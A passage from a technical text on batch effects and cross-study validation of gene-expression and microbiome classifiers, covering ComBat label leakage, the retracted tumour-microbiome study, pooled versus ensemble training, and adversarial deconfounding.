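A difference in disease prevalence between the training data and the clinic can upset calibration by itself. If half of the training samples are cases but only 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, every predicted log-odds value should fall by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so a predicted risk of 80% becomes 31%. Researchers can cause the same problem by balancing the classes before training. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh and van Smeden (2022) found that balancing made predicted risks badly inaccurate without improving the model's ability to distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. Moving the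 classification threshold gave a similar balance between missed cases and false alarms to the one achieved by balancing the classes.

These checks often leave part of the drop unexplained. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, differences in recorded patient characteristics explained very little of it, so matching the case mix may recover less in practice than in the example above. The rest could come from a batch shortcut, poor measurements in the new study, or a real difference in how genes relate to the disease. Measuring the same tumours twice under different handling conditions can isolate the effect of measurement, because the patients and labels stay the same. In *Making External Validation Valid for Molecular Classifier Development*, Wu, Huang and Qin used such paired microarray data, along with simulations, to study how handling and normalisation of the test samples affect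 external validation.

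## Correcting batch effects without leaking the label

Batch correction is meant to remove the batch signature from the profiles before an analyst trains a classifier on them. Its record in the studies above is mixed. ComBat multiplied the false findings in the Samoan methylation data, and it barely changed how well ovarian cancer survival models worked in new datasets. A correction has parameters estimated from samples, so it is as much a part of the classifier as the gene weights are, although analysts often treat it as data cleaning done before prediction. In a fair test, the correction must be estimated without the test patients' labels. For clinical use, a clinic must also be able to apply it to its next patient.

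### One gene through ComBat

For a single gene, ComBat models each reading as

reading = α + βx + γ + δε

Here α is the gene's average level, x is the label (1 for a case, 0 for a control), β is the difference between cases and controls, and ε is noise. For each batch, γ shifts all the readings up or down, and δ widens or narrows their spread. The program estimates these terms, subtracts α, βx and γ from the reading, divides the remainder by δ, and adds α and βx back.

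A small batch gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ for any one gene, so ComBat also uses the other genes. It assumes that the shifts of all genes in a batch follow a normal distribution, and it estimates that distribution's mean μ and variance τ² from the data. It then pulls each gene's raw shift γ̂ towards μ:

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²μ) / (nτ² + δ²)

where n is the number of samples in the batch. The program shrinks δ in a similar way.

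Suppose a gene has α = 8 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a batch of nine samples, its measurements average 1.2 too high and the standard deviation of their noise is 1.5. Across all genes in that batch, the shifts average 0.4 with a variance of 0.25. Both nτ² and δ² are then 2.25, so the shrunken shift is halfway between 1.2 and 0.4, at 0.8. With 90 samples it would be 1.13, because a larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of the gene's own shift.

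A control in this batch reads 10.3. Subtracting 8 and 0.8 leaves 1.5, dividing by 1.5 gives 1, and adding back 8 gives a corrected reading of 9.0. Suppose a case from the same batch also reads 10.3, and β is 0.5. Subtracting 8, 0.5 and 0.8 leaves 1.0, dividing by 1.5 gives 0.67, and adding back 8.5 gives 9.17. The corrected readings differ only because the analyst entered different labels. A new patient has no label to enter, so a clinic cannot use this version.

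### If the correction protects the label

Analysts include the βx term to preserve real differences between cases and controls. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that including it exaggerates those differences when batches hold different mixes of cases and controls.

The 200-sample example from the design check shows how. Batch A has 80 cases and 20 controls, and batch B has the reverse. The program estimates the label effect by comparing cases with controls inside each batch. Comparing 80 samples with 20 is only as precise as comparing 32 with 32, so the two batches together give the precision of 64 cases and 64 controls. The program then builds this estimate, including its error, into all 200 corrected samples. A later analysis that ignores batch assumes the precision of 100 cases and 100 controls, which makes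 the usual test statistic, F, about 1.56 times too large. Among 20,000 genes unrelated to the disease, about 170 would pass a threshold of P < 0.001, instead of the expected 20.

Larger studies have the same problem. Nygaard's team generated random numbers for 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, with the two groups split 1:5 in one batch and 5:1 in the other. After ComBat, the excess of small P values was similar at all three sizes.

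They also reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. ComBat with the treatment protected, followed by an ordinary test, found 2,011 genes that differed. A single model that included both treatment and batch found 11. For a better balanced dataset from the original ComBat paper, the counts were 1,003 and 377. Nygaard and colleagues recommend the single model, which *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls a "one-step" method. It works for testing genes but doesn't directly solve the prediction problem, because a model has no estimate of the batch term for a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

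The same error can make a useless classifier look accurate. Suppose all 200 samples contain pure noise, and the analyst subtracts the estimated batch effects with the label protected, then runs ten-fold random-split cross-validation. The classifier weights each gene by half the difference between its class averages. For one gene, a held-out sample's score is shifted towards its own label by an average of

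φ² / (N(1 − φ²)) = 0.36 / (200 × 0.64) = 0.0028

where φ is the correlation of 0.6 between batch and label and N is the number of samples. The score's noise is about 0.091, so a single gene is no use. Over 1,000 independent genes, however, the shifts add up to 2.8 while the noise grows only to 0.091 × √1,000, or 2.9. The average held-out sample therefore scores almost one standard deviation on the correct side of zero, and the classifier appears to be 83% accurate. On new patients it would be right half the time. ComBat's shrinkage can reduce the effect, but Soneson's simulations found the same kind of bias after ComBat.

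An easy way to check for this leak is to replace the profiles with random noise, keep the real batches and labels, and run the whole procedure, including the correction. Apart from chance variation, an AUC above 0.5 must then come from the procedure. Shuffling the labels after correction is not enough, because it also breaks any link the correction created between the labels and the data.

### If it does not protect the label

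Leaving out the βx term avoids this leak but removes real signal. Suppose a gene's expression is truly higher in cases by d, and the analyst subtracts each batch's average. Cases make up 80% of batch A, so its average includes 0.8d of disease signal, while batch B's includes only 0.2d. After the subtraction, the overall difference between cases and controls is 0.64d, so more than a third of the signal is lost.

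Batch correction removes much less of the label's signal when batch and label are unrelated. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, applied ComBat without a label term to image features from TCGA colon cancer slides. With one of their three image models, the AUC for identifying the contributing hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51. Microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, had no significant association with hospital, and the AUC for predicting it stayed at 0.67. Race was strongly associated with hospital and became harder to predict after correction.

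### The tumour microbiome retraction

The best-known dispute over label leakage through correction concerns microbes in tumours. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched TCGA's sequencing data for DNA and RNA fragments that did not match the human genome, and compared them with microbial genomes. They reported distinct microbial signatures for most of 33 cancer types, in blood as well as tissue. They also used microbial fragments in plasma to distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), the study was key to founding the diagnostics company Micronoma and received 610 citations.

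Poore's team corrected the microbial counts to remove differences between hospitals and sequencing centres. They used a program called voom to convert the counts to logarithms, then a second program, SNM, to remove variation associated with technical variables. They trained their classifiers on the corrected data.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) found two problems. The first was that most of the supposed microbial fragments were human. The reference database lacked the human genome but included unfinished bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA. Poore's data averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample across 156 bladder samples, whereas Gihawi's team found 36.

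The second problem arose during correction. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any fragments of *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, and it had two. After correction, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical cancers had the identical value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature for recognising adrenocortical cancer. Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, and trained classifiers on the corrected values. Across 32 cancers, the classifiers had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90. Fourteen matched or beat the published classifiers.

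Normalization and batch adjustment can add information about cancer type to a feature whose counts are all zero. Voom adds 0.5 to each count before dividing by the sample's total and taking the logarithm. A count of zero becomes −1 in a sample with one million microbial fragments and −4 in a sample with eight million, so the feature's value now depends on the total. The second step then adjusts these values by centre and hospital. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that ten cancer types came only from the University of North Carolina's sequencing centre, while Washington University's supplied only four types. An adjustment that depends on the centre can therefore carry information about the cancer, even if cancer type is not an input. Hospital is even more informative, because each TCGA site code belongs to a single cancer type.

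The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that their correction had not used cancer type. They also trained classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres, on both raw and corrected counts, and found that the two gave equivalent AUCs and similar sets of important microbes. They accepted that centres and hospitals were unevenly distributed across cancers, and that the correction could in theory have indirectly introduced information about cancer type, but considered this unimportant in practice.

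The comparison within centres is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adjustment that adds the same amount to every sample from a centre doesn't change any comparison inside that centre. Such an adjustment would pass this test even if it made the centres, and therefore the cancers, easier to tell apart in the merged data used for the original classifiers. The raw counts did predict cancer type within centres, but hospital signatures could also have produced that result. They could also explain how the team's new analysis, which removed human DNA more strictly, distinguished tumour types with a balanced accuracy of 83%.

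Two researchers who had also signed the reply later offered a better defence. *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (Austin and Korem, 2025) used a simple transformation that divides each value by the sample's geometric mean and takes the logarithm. The transformation uses no labels and no other samples, so it cannot leak anything by itself. Yet in three of Gihawi's four examples it also produced values associated with cancer type, because the overall mix of microbes differed between the groups. Label-specific values in a nearly empty feature therefore do not prove leakage. But Austin and Korem say their work neither rules out leakage nor validates the original analysis. If most of the counts were misclassified human DNA, a difference in the overall mix need not reflect microbes either.

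*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". The senior author, Rob Knight, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. At least a dozen other studies had used the data. In a *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these, a study on predicting survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce its results with an updated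 method.

Some microbial signals persist under stricter analysis. Zhu and colleagues cite human papillomavirus, which remained the most abundant microbe in cervical cancer. The virus is a known cause of that cancer, which is independent evidence that the signal is real.

### Corrections that work on new patients

In its standard form, ComBat needs all batches at once, so adding a new patient changes the corrected training data and therefore the classifier. A single patient also makes a batch of one, whose average for each gene is that patient's own reading. Subtracting it sets each gene to its average in the training data, which erases the patient's profile. If a study corrected its test samples as a group, its reported accuracy applies only to a clinic that can wait for a similar group of patients.

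Add-on correction solves the first problem by keeping the training data fixed and adjusting only the new samples to match. Reference-batch ComBat does this with the training set as the reference batch, but it needs enough new samples to estimate their batch's average and spread.

Two other approaches can correct one patient's sample at a time. Frozen surrogate variable analysis stores the hidden patterns of variation found in the training data, estimates how strongly each one appears in the new sample, and subtracts them. Add-on quantile normalisation ranks the new sample's readings, then replaces the highest with the average highest reading in the training samples, the second highest with the average second highest, and so on.

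Hornung, Causeur and colleagues (2016), in *Improving cross-study prediction through addon batch effect adjustment and addon normalization*, tested these methods on 34 microarray datasets. They trained a classifier on each dataset to predict patients' sex, then tested it on the other 33. Sex is easy to predict from gene expression, and cross-validation errors were close to zero, so errors in other datasets were mostly due to differences between studies.

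Add-on quantile normalisation improved many of the results and made none worse. Add-on ComBat and simple mean-centring usually helped more when there were enough test samples, but with only five they often made results slightly worse. Frozen surrogate variables never helped and often made predictions worse, probably because the method assumes that new samples resemble the training data, and samples from another study often don't. Combining quantile normalisation with batch correction did not improve results further.

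The benefit of correction also depended on the classifier. Boosting, the approach behind CoxBoost, was almost perfect without correction, and correction tended to make it worse. Random forests did worse when the training and test data had different shares of men and women. In the worst cases, after ComBat, they assigned almost every test sample to the sex that was more common in the training data.

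Centring a clinic's data to match the training average can distort its patients' readings when the two groups have different proportions of cases. Suppose that half of the training samples are cases but only 10% of the clinic's patients are, and that a gene's reading is on average d higher in cases. The disease raises the training average by 0.5d but the clinic's by only 0.1d. Matching the two averages therefore adds 0.4d to every patient's reading, which makes healthy people look more like cases. A screening clinic would almost always have this problem, since few of the people it tests have the disease.

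Rank-based features, such as the gene pairs in the lung study, avoid this problem because they compare genes within a single sample. But batch effects commonly differ between genes, so they can reverse the order of a pair. If gene A reads 5 and gene B reads 6, a batch effect that raises only gene A by 2 puts it above gene B. Such reversals may be one reason the gene-pair classifier did so poorly on asthma in new studies.

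### Sixteen preprocessing pipelines

Van, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines for transcriptomic predictions*, tested whether preprocessing helps a classifier identify which of 14 tissues a sample came from when the sample comes from a new dataset. They trained a support vector machine on 6,295 TCGA samples and tried all 16 combinations of four normalisation options, with or without batch correction and with or without rescaling each gene. One test set was GTEx, with 3,340 normal samples. The other combined 876 samples from the International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC) and several smaller studies in the GEO archive.

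The table shows the weighted F1 score. For each tissue, F1 combines the share of that tissue's samples that the model classifies correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that tissue that are correct. The weighted score gives larger classes more weight.

| Preprocessing | GTEx | ICGC and GEO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Quantile normalisation only | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Batch correction only | 0.76 | 0.57 |
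| Quantile normalisation, batch correction and rescaling | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gene-by-gene quantile normalisation and batch correction | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The best pipeline for GTEx raised the score by 0.06 there but lowered it by 0.22 on the other test set, where no pipeline improved on the unprocessed data. A neural network from another group, also trained on TCGA, likewise improved on GTEx and got worse on the other set. Van's team corrected the training and test data together, which can inflate the scores. With reference-batch ComBat, which leaves the training data unchanged, the gains on GTEx were slightly smaller, and they disappeared without normalisation or rescaling.

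Even on GTEx, scores for individual tissues changed greatly in both directions, which the average does not show. With the best pipeline, the F1 score for stomach and oesophagus rose from 0.04 to 0.59, while the score for pancreas fell from 0.78 to 0.01. In TCGA, one sequencing centre had processed all the stomach and oesophagus samples and another had processed everything else, so centre and tissue were fully confounded for that class.

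The mix of tissues may explain much of the contrast between the two test sets. Stomach and oesophagus, which benefited most, made up 21% of GTEx but only 2% of the second set. Pancreas made up 8% of GTEx but 39% of the second set, where liver made up another 40%. The average profile of the second set was therefore largely a mixture of liver and pancreas, and matching it to the average of 14 tissues would remove much of what distinguishes those two tissues. Van and colleagues also suspected the imbalance and retrained the model on only the six tissues in the second set. This did not help, but it matched only the list of tissues, not their proportions.

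Uneven class shares are common in diagnostic data too. Correction did not restore accuracy across cohorts in the Alzheimer's microbiome data discussed later, and it lowered performance in some cell-free DNA data. Neural networks that learn to remove batch effects during training also struggle when batch and label coincide. The safest approach is to treat correction like any other classifier setting, with "no correction" as one option. The analyst compares the options by holding out whole studies in the inner folds and correcting each one without its labels, in groups of samples no larger than the clinic will have.

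## Training on several studies: one pooled model or an ensemble

Besides applying batch correction to the data before training, a team with data from several studies can change how it trains. The usual approach is to merge all the samples and train one pooled model, with or without correction. A study-specific ensemble instead trains a separate model on each study and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

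### How a pooled model learns the study

A model trained within one study cannot learn the offsets between studies, because all its training samples have the same offset. A pooled model can learn them if the proportion of cases differs between studies and the model does not adjust for study.

In the two-feature model from the first section, a classifier trained in either laboratory alone uses only feature 1, the biology, and not feature 2, the batch. The share of cases in each laboratory shifts its classifier's log-odds, up by 2.2 for one and down by 2.2 for the other. These shifts cancel when the ensemble averages the two log-odds, so in a new laboratory it has an AUC of 0.76 and a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 0.67 and 53% for the pooled model.

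A pooled model can match this if it has study intercepts, meaning a separate constant for each study:

log-odds = a(study) + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2

The intercepts account for the difference in case share. Feature 2 is unrelated to the label within either laboratory, so w₂ goes to zero. A new laboratory has no intercept of its own, so the analyst has to use the average of the others or estimate one from labelled samples. Any penalty on large weights should exclude the intercepts, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by spreading the difference between studies over the weights of many genes.

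Neither pooling the studies nor using an ensemble removes a shortcut that exists inside a study. If one hospital ran most of its cases on a single plate, the model for that study can learn to recognize the plate. Averaging the models' predictions dilutes the shortcut when the other models do not share it, but if the cases are older than the controls in every study, all the models can learn age. Both methods also need studies that contain cases and controls.

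### Building an ensemble

Prasad Patil and Giovanni Parmigiani proposed multi-study ensembles in *Training replicable predictors in multiple studies* (2018). The version that Parmigiani (2022) presents in *Replicability of predictions across studies* has two stages. The first trains one model on each of the K studies, using any algorithm. In the second, called stacking, every model predicts the label of every training sample, including those from the other studies. A regression of the true labels on these K sets of predictions then gives each model a weight. For a new patient with profile x, the ensemble predicts

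ŷ(x) = w₁ŷ₁(x) + w₂ŷ₂(x) + … + w_K ŷ_K(x)

Stacking is one of five weighting schemes that Patil and Parmigiani tested, as listed in *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction*:

| Scheme | What sets a model's weight |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Nothing; all weights are equal |
| Size | The number of samples in its training study |
| Cross-study performance | How well it predicts the other training studies |
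| Stacking | One regression on the samples of all studies |
| Averaged stacking | A regression within each study, averaged over studies |

Suppose three models have average AUCs of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55 when tested on each other's studies. Weights proportional to how far each AUC exceeds 0.5 would be 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. The third model may have learned a local shortcut or had too few patients, but its influence shrinks in either case. A simple average of models trained on each of Bernau's eight breast cancer datasets would give a quarter of the weight to those trained on the two outliers, CAL and MSK.

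A weakness of stacking is that each model also predicts the samples it was trained on, usually too well. With two studies of equal size, half of the predictions that determine a model's weight are for samples it was trained on. Parmigiani lists a later variant by Ren and colleagues that avoids this reuse of data.

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019) report in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning* that, in simulations by Patil and Parmigiani, merging worked better when the studies were similar and ensembles worked better once the studies differed enough. When studies differed, ensembles could also generalise better than meta-analysis, which averages the models' coefficients instead of their predictions.

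### The trade-off with two studies

A case with one gene and two studies is enough to show why the better method depends on how much the studies differ. Suppose the gene is standardised within each study and the outcome is a continuous measurement. In study k,

outcome = (β + γₖ) × gene + noise

Here β is the slope common to all studies, and γₖ is study k's deviation from it, with mean zero and variance T. The noise has variance S. A study with n samples estimates its own slope with sampling variance S/n, so its estimate varies around β with variance T + S/n.

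Let one study have 900 samples and the other 100. The pooled slope gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while a simple average gives each a weight of 0.5. The variances around β are

- pooled: (0.9² + 0.1²)T + S/1,000 = 0.82T + 0.001S
- ensemble: (0.5² + 0.5²)T + 0.5²(S/900 + S/100) = 0.5T + 0.00278S

Pooling makes better use of the patients, so it has less sampling noise, but it depends heavily on whatever is peculiar to the large study. The two variances are equal when 0.32T = 0.00178S, or T ≈ 0.0056S. Pooling is better when T is below that value, and the ensemble is better when T is above it.

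0.0056S is also the average of the two sampling variances, S/900 and S/100, and the same rule holds for any two studies of unequal size. Pooling therefore does better as long as the variance of the true slopes between studies is smaller than the average sampling variance of their estimates. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, pooling loses its advantage when the standard deviation of the true slopes reaches 0.075. A gene with an average slope of 0.3 would then have a slope between about 0.15 and 0.45 in 95% of studies, which is not extreme variation.

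In this simple case, the pooled model is an ensemble weighted by study size, so pooling and ensembling differ only in their weights. The best weights are proportional to 1/(T + S/n). They are proportional to study size when T is zero and approach equality as T grows. At the transition, where pooling and equal weights give the same variance, the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and reduce that variance by 16%.

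### The general transition point

Guan and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of studies and predictors. They measure heterogeneity as the sum of the variances of the slopes between studies, divided by the number of predictors. If all slopes vary by the same amount, an ensemble with fixed weights has a lower expected squared error exactly when heterogeneity reaches

τ = S × (extra sampling variance of the ensemble, per unit of S) / (extra between-study variance of the pooled model, per unit of T)

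For the two studies above, this is 0.00178S / 0.32. With equal weights, the transition point exists unless the studies have the same size and the same predictor variances and correlations. If some slopes vary more than others, the transition point becomes an interval, with pooling better below it and ensembling better above it.

With many studies of n samples each and one normally distributed predictor of variance v, the transition point approaches S/((n − 2)v). For v = 1, that is 0.026S with 40 samples per study and 0.0025S with 400. Larger studies favour ensembling because each study's model is already precise.

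Omics studies usually have more genes than patients, which can reverse the advantage. Guan's team argues that for ridge regression, merging should always end up more accurate than ensembling if the number of studies grows while their size stays fixed. The merged data eventually contain more samples than genes, but each study-specific model still has too few samples, and its penalty keeps biasing the weights. Pooling may therefore be the better choice for twenty studies of 50 patients each, even when their slopes differ noticeably.

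To check the theory, they simulated outcomes for four training studies and four test studies of 40 samples, using real gene-expression values from ovarian cancer. The transition points for least squares and ridge regression agreed with the formulas, and those for the lasso and neural networks were similar. Random forests did worse overall and never reached a transition point in the range tested, possibly because the true relationships were linear. Beyond the transition, the ensembles predicted only slightly better than the pooled models, and all the methods predicted poorly when heterogeneity was high.

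They also tried the rule on real data, predicting women's cholesterol from gut bacteria. The table gives heterogeneity and the transition thresholds as square roots, which puts them on the scale of a slope's standard deviation.

| Training data | Estimated heterogeneity | Threshold, least squares | Threshold, ridge | Lower test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random parts of one study | 0.005 | 0.266 | 0.050 | Pooled |
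| Two different studies | 18.3 | 15.2 | 4.4 | Ensemble |

The rule picked the better method both times, but the test set for the two-study comparison had only 32 samples from 13 women. Guan's team also warns that heterogeneity estimates are imprecise when there are few studies. Even if a single slope were measured without error in five studies, the 95% interval for its standard deviation between studies would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. An analyst will therefore often be unable to tell which side of the rule's threshold the data are on.

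The theory also assumes that the weights and penalties are fixed in advance, that the slopes deviate independently of one another, and that all studies measure the predictors on the same scale. The last assumption rules out the offsets that create a batch shortcut, so a pooled model without study intercepts can fail even when the slopes are identical across studies and the theory favours pooling.

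In 2024, Guan and colleagues revised the paper as *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction* and allowed the average relationship between predictors and outcome to be curved. The transition point then depends on the curve's shape, which the analyst has to estimate. Parmigiani also lists an extension to boosting by Shyr and colleagues.

Random forests are already ensembles of decision trees, so *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners* extends the method by weighting individual trees instead of whole forests. The analyst can then drop the trees that fail in other studies and keep the rest of the forest. Ramchandran, Mukherjee and Parmigiani (2021) cite research suggesting that predictions can also improve if the analyst first groups similar samples with a clustering algorithm and then trains an ensemble on the clusters. An ensemble's advantage therefore may not come from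 differences between studies. To test this, the analyst can divide the merged samples at random into groups as large as the original studies and train the ensemble again. If it predicts just as well, the study boundaries were not the reason for the original ensemble's success.

### Ensembles and batch correction in tuberculosis data

*Robustifying genomic classifiers to batch effects via ensemble learning* (Zhang, Johnson and Parmigiani, 2019) compared ensembles with the more common practice of merging batches and applying ComBat. Its simulations used gene expression from people infected with tuberculosis to predict who would later develop the disease. The training data came from an African study of 181 adolescents, and the test data from 399 other people in Africa.

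Each simulation drew three batches from the training study, each with ten people who progressed to disease and ten who did not. It then shifted the readings of the 1,000 most variable genes down in one batch and up in another, by 0, 3 or 5 units on a logarithmic scale. It also changed the variance of these readings. At a severity of 4, for example, one batch had a quarter of the original variance and another had four times the original. The test data stayed unaltered. A shift of 5 is about four times the standard deviation of a typical gene in the unaltered batches, so the strongest effects were severe.

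A random forest trained without added batch effects had an AUC of 0.685 on the test data. Merging with ComBat was better than the ensembles when the batches had no shift and less than a threefold change in variance, but the ensembles were better when the batch effects were larger. For support vector machines, the two methods were already about equal at a twofold change in variance. Doubling the size of the batches or using five batches gave the same pattern.

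The design put the ensembles at a disadvantage in one respect, because the team generated the batch effects from the same model that ComBat uses to remove them. They expect ensembles to gain more when batch effects take another form. But every batch had equal numbers of progressors and non-progressors, so a classifier could not use batch to predict progression. The simulations therefore test how well each method works with distorted measurements, but not how well it works when batch and outcome are confounded.

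Zhang and colleagues then used three real studies to distinguish active tuberculosis from latent infection. They trained on two studies at a time and tested on the third, combining the lasso, random forests and support vector machines in each ensemble. The last three columns show how often, across 100 bootstrap samples of the test patients, an ensemble had a higher AUC than merging with ComBat. The column before them gives the AUC of a confounder-only baseline in the two training studies, calculated from their numbers of active and latent cases.

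| Test study | Active cases / all patients | AUC of study alone in training data | Size weights | Cross-study weights | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 16 / 120 | 0.53 | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| India | 25 / 44 | 0.72 | 84% | 48% | 76% |
| United States | 35 / 70 | 0.73 | 73% | 85% | 20% |

The ensembles' advantage was most consistent for the African test set, where study alone was nearly useless for predicting the label. If the ensembles had done better mainly by avoiding the study shortcut, their advantage should have been most consistent where study alone predicted the label well. Three comparisons are too few to establish whether avoiding the shortcut explains the advantage, and the African test set had only 16 active cases. The percentages also reflect only chance variation among test patients, so 97% is not the probability that an ensemble would outperform the pooled model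 in a fourth study.

The 20% for stacking on the American data shows the danger of estimating weights from only two studies. Most of the weight went to a support vector machine trained on the African data. That model was accurate in both training studies but did worse than the others in the American study. The American study used microarrays while the other two used RNA sequencing, and the patients' ages and populations also differed across the three, so the studies differed by much more than ordinary batch effects.

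A later comparison, *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction*, found a smaller advantage for ensembles. They performed slightly better than merging on six tuberculosis studies but not on microbiome studies of colorectal cancer.

### Choices for the builder

The first decision is where the model will be used. Parmigiani distinguishes generalist training, for a study or hospital that contributed no data, from specialist training, for one that did. A hospital that supplied 500 of the training patients may do best with a model that gives extra weight to its own data, including its local peculiarities, but those peculiarities only add error at a hospital that supplied no data.

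For a pooled linear model, study intercepts are a sensible default whenever the share of cases differs between studies. They add one parameter per study and remove the most direct way that genes identifying the study could improve the fit. Decision trees are harder to control, because a tree given the study as an input may still split first on genes that carry the same information. Training a separate forest on each study avoids that problem, provided each study is large enough.

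Neither method supplies the right threshold for a new clinic, so the analyst may still have to recalibrate the model there.

Weighting models by study size works well when the studies differ little. Equal weights are safer when the studies differ a lot but each is large enough to produce a decent model. Weighting by cross-study performance can exclude bad models, but the weights are estimates, and with two training studies each model's weight is based on only one other study. Zhang's team suggests this is probably why size weights beat merging most consistently in their data.

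Another option is to favour studies whose profiles resemble those of the target hospital, and the R package *studyStrap* supports this. This approach needs no labels from that hospital, but the profiles may look alike because the two laboratories use the same machine rather than because their patients are similar.

Ensembles have a practical advantage when hospitals cannot share patient data, because each hospital can train its own model and share only the model. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied such ensembles for models based on health records in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*.

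The number of studies often matters more than the choice between pooling and ensembling. With K studies of n samples each, the error in applying the averaged slope to a new study has a variance of

T + (T + S/n) / K

The first T is the new study's own deviation, which training data from other studies cannot remove. If T = 0.02S, two studies of 1,000 patients each give a variance of 0.0305S, while ten studies of 100 each give 0.023S with half as many patients in total.

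Since heterogeneity is hard to estimate, the most reliable way to choose between the methods is to try both in the inner folds of a leave-one-study-out validation. That takes at least four studies, with one for the final test, one for comparing the methods, and two for training. The comparison should cover the spread of the results as well as their average. Parmigiani calls a classifier ε-replicable if its average usefulness, such as its share of correct predictions, differs by no more than ε between any two studies. A small ε is not enough, because a classifier that guesses at random performs equally poorly in every study.

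## Training a model to ignore batch

Study intercepts and ensembles stop a model from learning the offsets between studies, but they leave the batch signature in the profiles. Adversarial training is meant to remove that signature while the model learns. One part of the model learns to recognise the batch, and training penalises the rest of the model when that part succeeds. The goal is a domain-invariant representation, a learned summary of the profile whose distribution is the same in every batch.

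### An encoder and two predictors

The model has three parts, usually small neural networks:

- The encoder turns a profile into a shorter list of numbers, z, which is the representation.
- The label predictor estimates the diagnosis from z.
- The batch predictor, or adversary, estimates the batch from z.

Each predictor has a loss that falls as its predictions improve. With two equally common batches, the usual loss is ln 2, or 0.69, when the adversary guesses, and it approaches zero when the adversary is confidently right. Training changes the adversary's weights to reduce the batch loss. It changes the weights of the encoder and the label predictor to reduce

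label loss − λ × batch loss

so the encoder benefits when z gives little away about the batch.

Gradient reversal trains the encoder and the adversary in one pass. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight. Gradient reversal inserts a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The same step that improves the adversary's predictions then changes the encoder to make them worse. Some models instead alternate between updating the adversary with the encoder frozen and updating the encoder with the adversary frozen.

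A batch loss above 0.69 is not necessarily better than one at 0.69. The adversary may be wrong more often than right, in which case z still identifies the batch and reversing the adversary's predictions would make them mostly correct. Training can oscillate in this way without converging.

The setting λ controls the balance between predicting the diagnosis and hiding the batch. At zero, the result is an ordinary pooled model. If λ is very large, the encoder can do best by giving every sample the same z, which removes all information about the batch but also all information about the diagnosis.

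The two-feature model from the first section shows why the right λ is hard to recognise. Suppose the encoder computes feature 1 + w × feature 2, and the adversary can only compare averages. When λ is zero, w is about 1.3. The best w for a new laboratory is 0, which leaves only the biology. But feature 1 also differs between the batches, because 90% of the samples in batch +1 are cases, compared with 10% in batch −1. It averages 0.4 in batch +1 and −0.4 in batch −1, and identifies the batch 65% of the time. A very large λ removes this difference too, by setting w to −0.2, since 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.

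Accuracy on the original data is then 57%, compared with 69% for feature 1 alone. Balanced accuracy at the new laboratory is less affected, at 68%, because all its samples share the same batch offset. The outcome would be worse if an earlier correction had already removed feature 2, because the encoder would have only feature 1, and a large λ would drive that feature's weight to zero.

At the ideal setting, the adversary is right 65% of the time, so training the model until the adversary is right only 50% of the time goes too far. As with batch correction, the analyst has to choose λ on studies held out in the inner folds, with zero as one of the options.

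### An adversarial autoencoder for gene expression

Dincer, Janizek and Lee (2020) described an early version for gene expression in *Adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for learning robust gene expression embeddings*. The encoder in their model, AD-AE, is half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a profile and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. AD-AE has no label predictor, so reconstruction error replaces the label loss, and λ is 1. When they trained an ordinary autoencoder on two breast cancer studies, 78% of the compressed values were correlated with the study a sample came from, which showed the need for an adversary.

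The team trained the autoencoder alone, then the adversary alone, and then alternated between them. The main dataset held 1,139 breast tumours from five studies. The team grouped 13,018 genes into 1,000 clusters, which the encoder compressed to 100 values.

For the transfer test, the researchers trained AD-AE on four studies and applied the encoder to a fifth. A penalised linear model then predicted oestrogen receptor status and tumour grade from the encoder's 100 values. They compared AD-AE with an ordinary autoencoder and with autoencoders trained after mean-centring, gene standardisation or ComBat. On held-out tumours from the four training studies, AD-AE was barely better than these competitors for receptor status and worse for grade. On the fifth study, it was the best for both.

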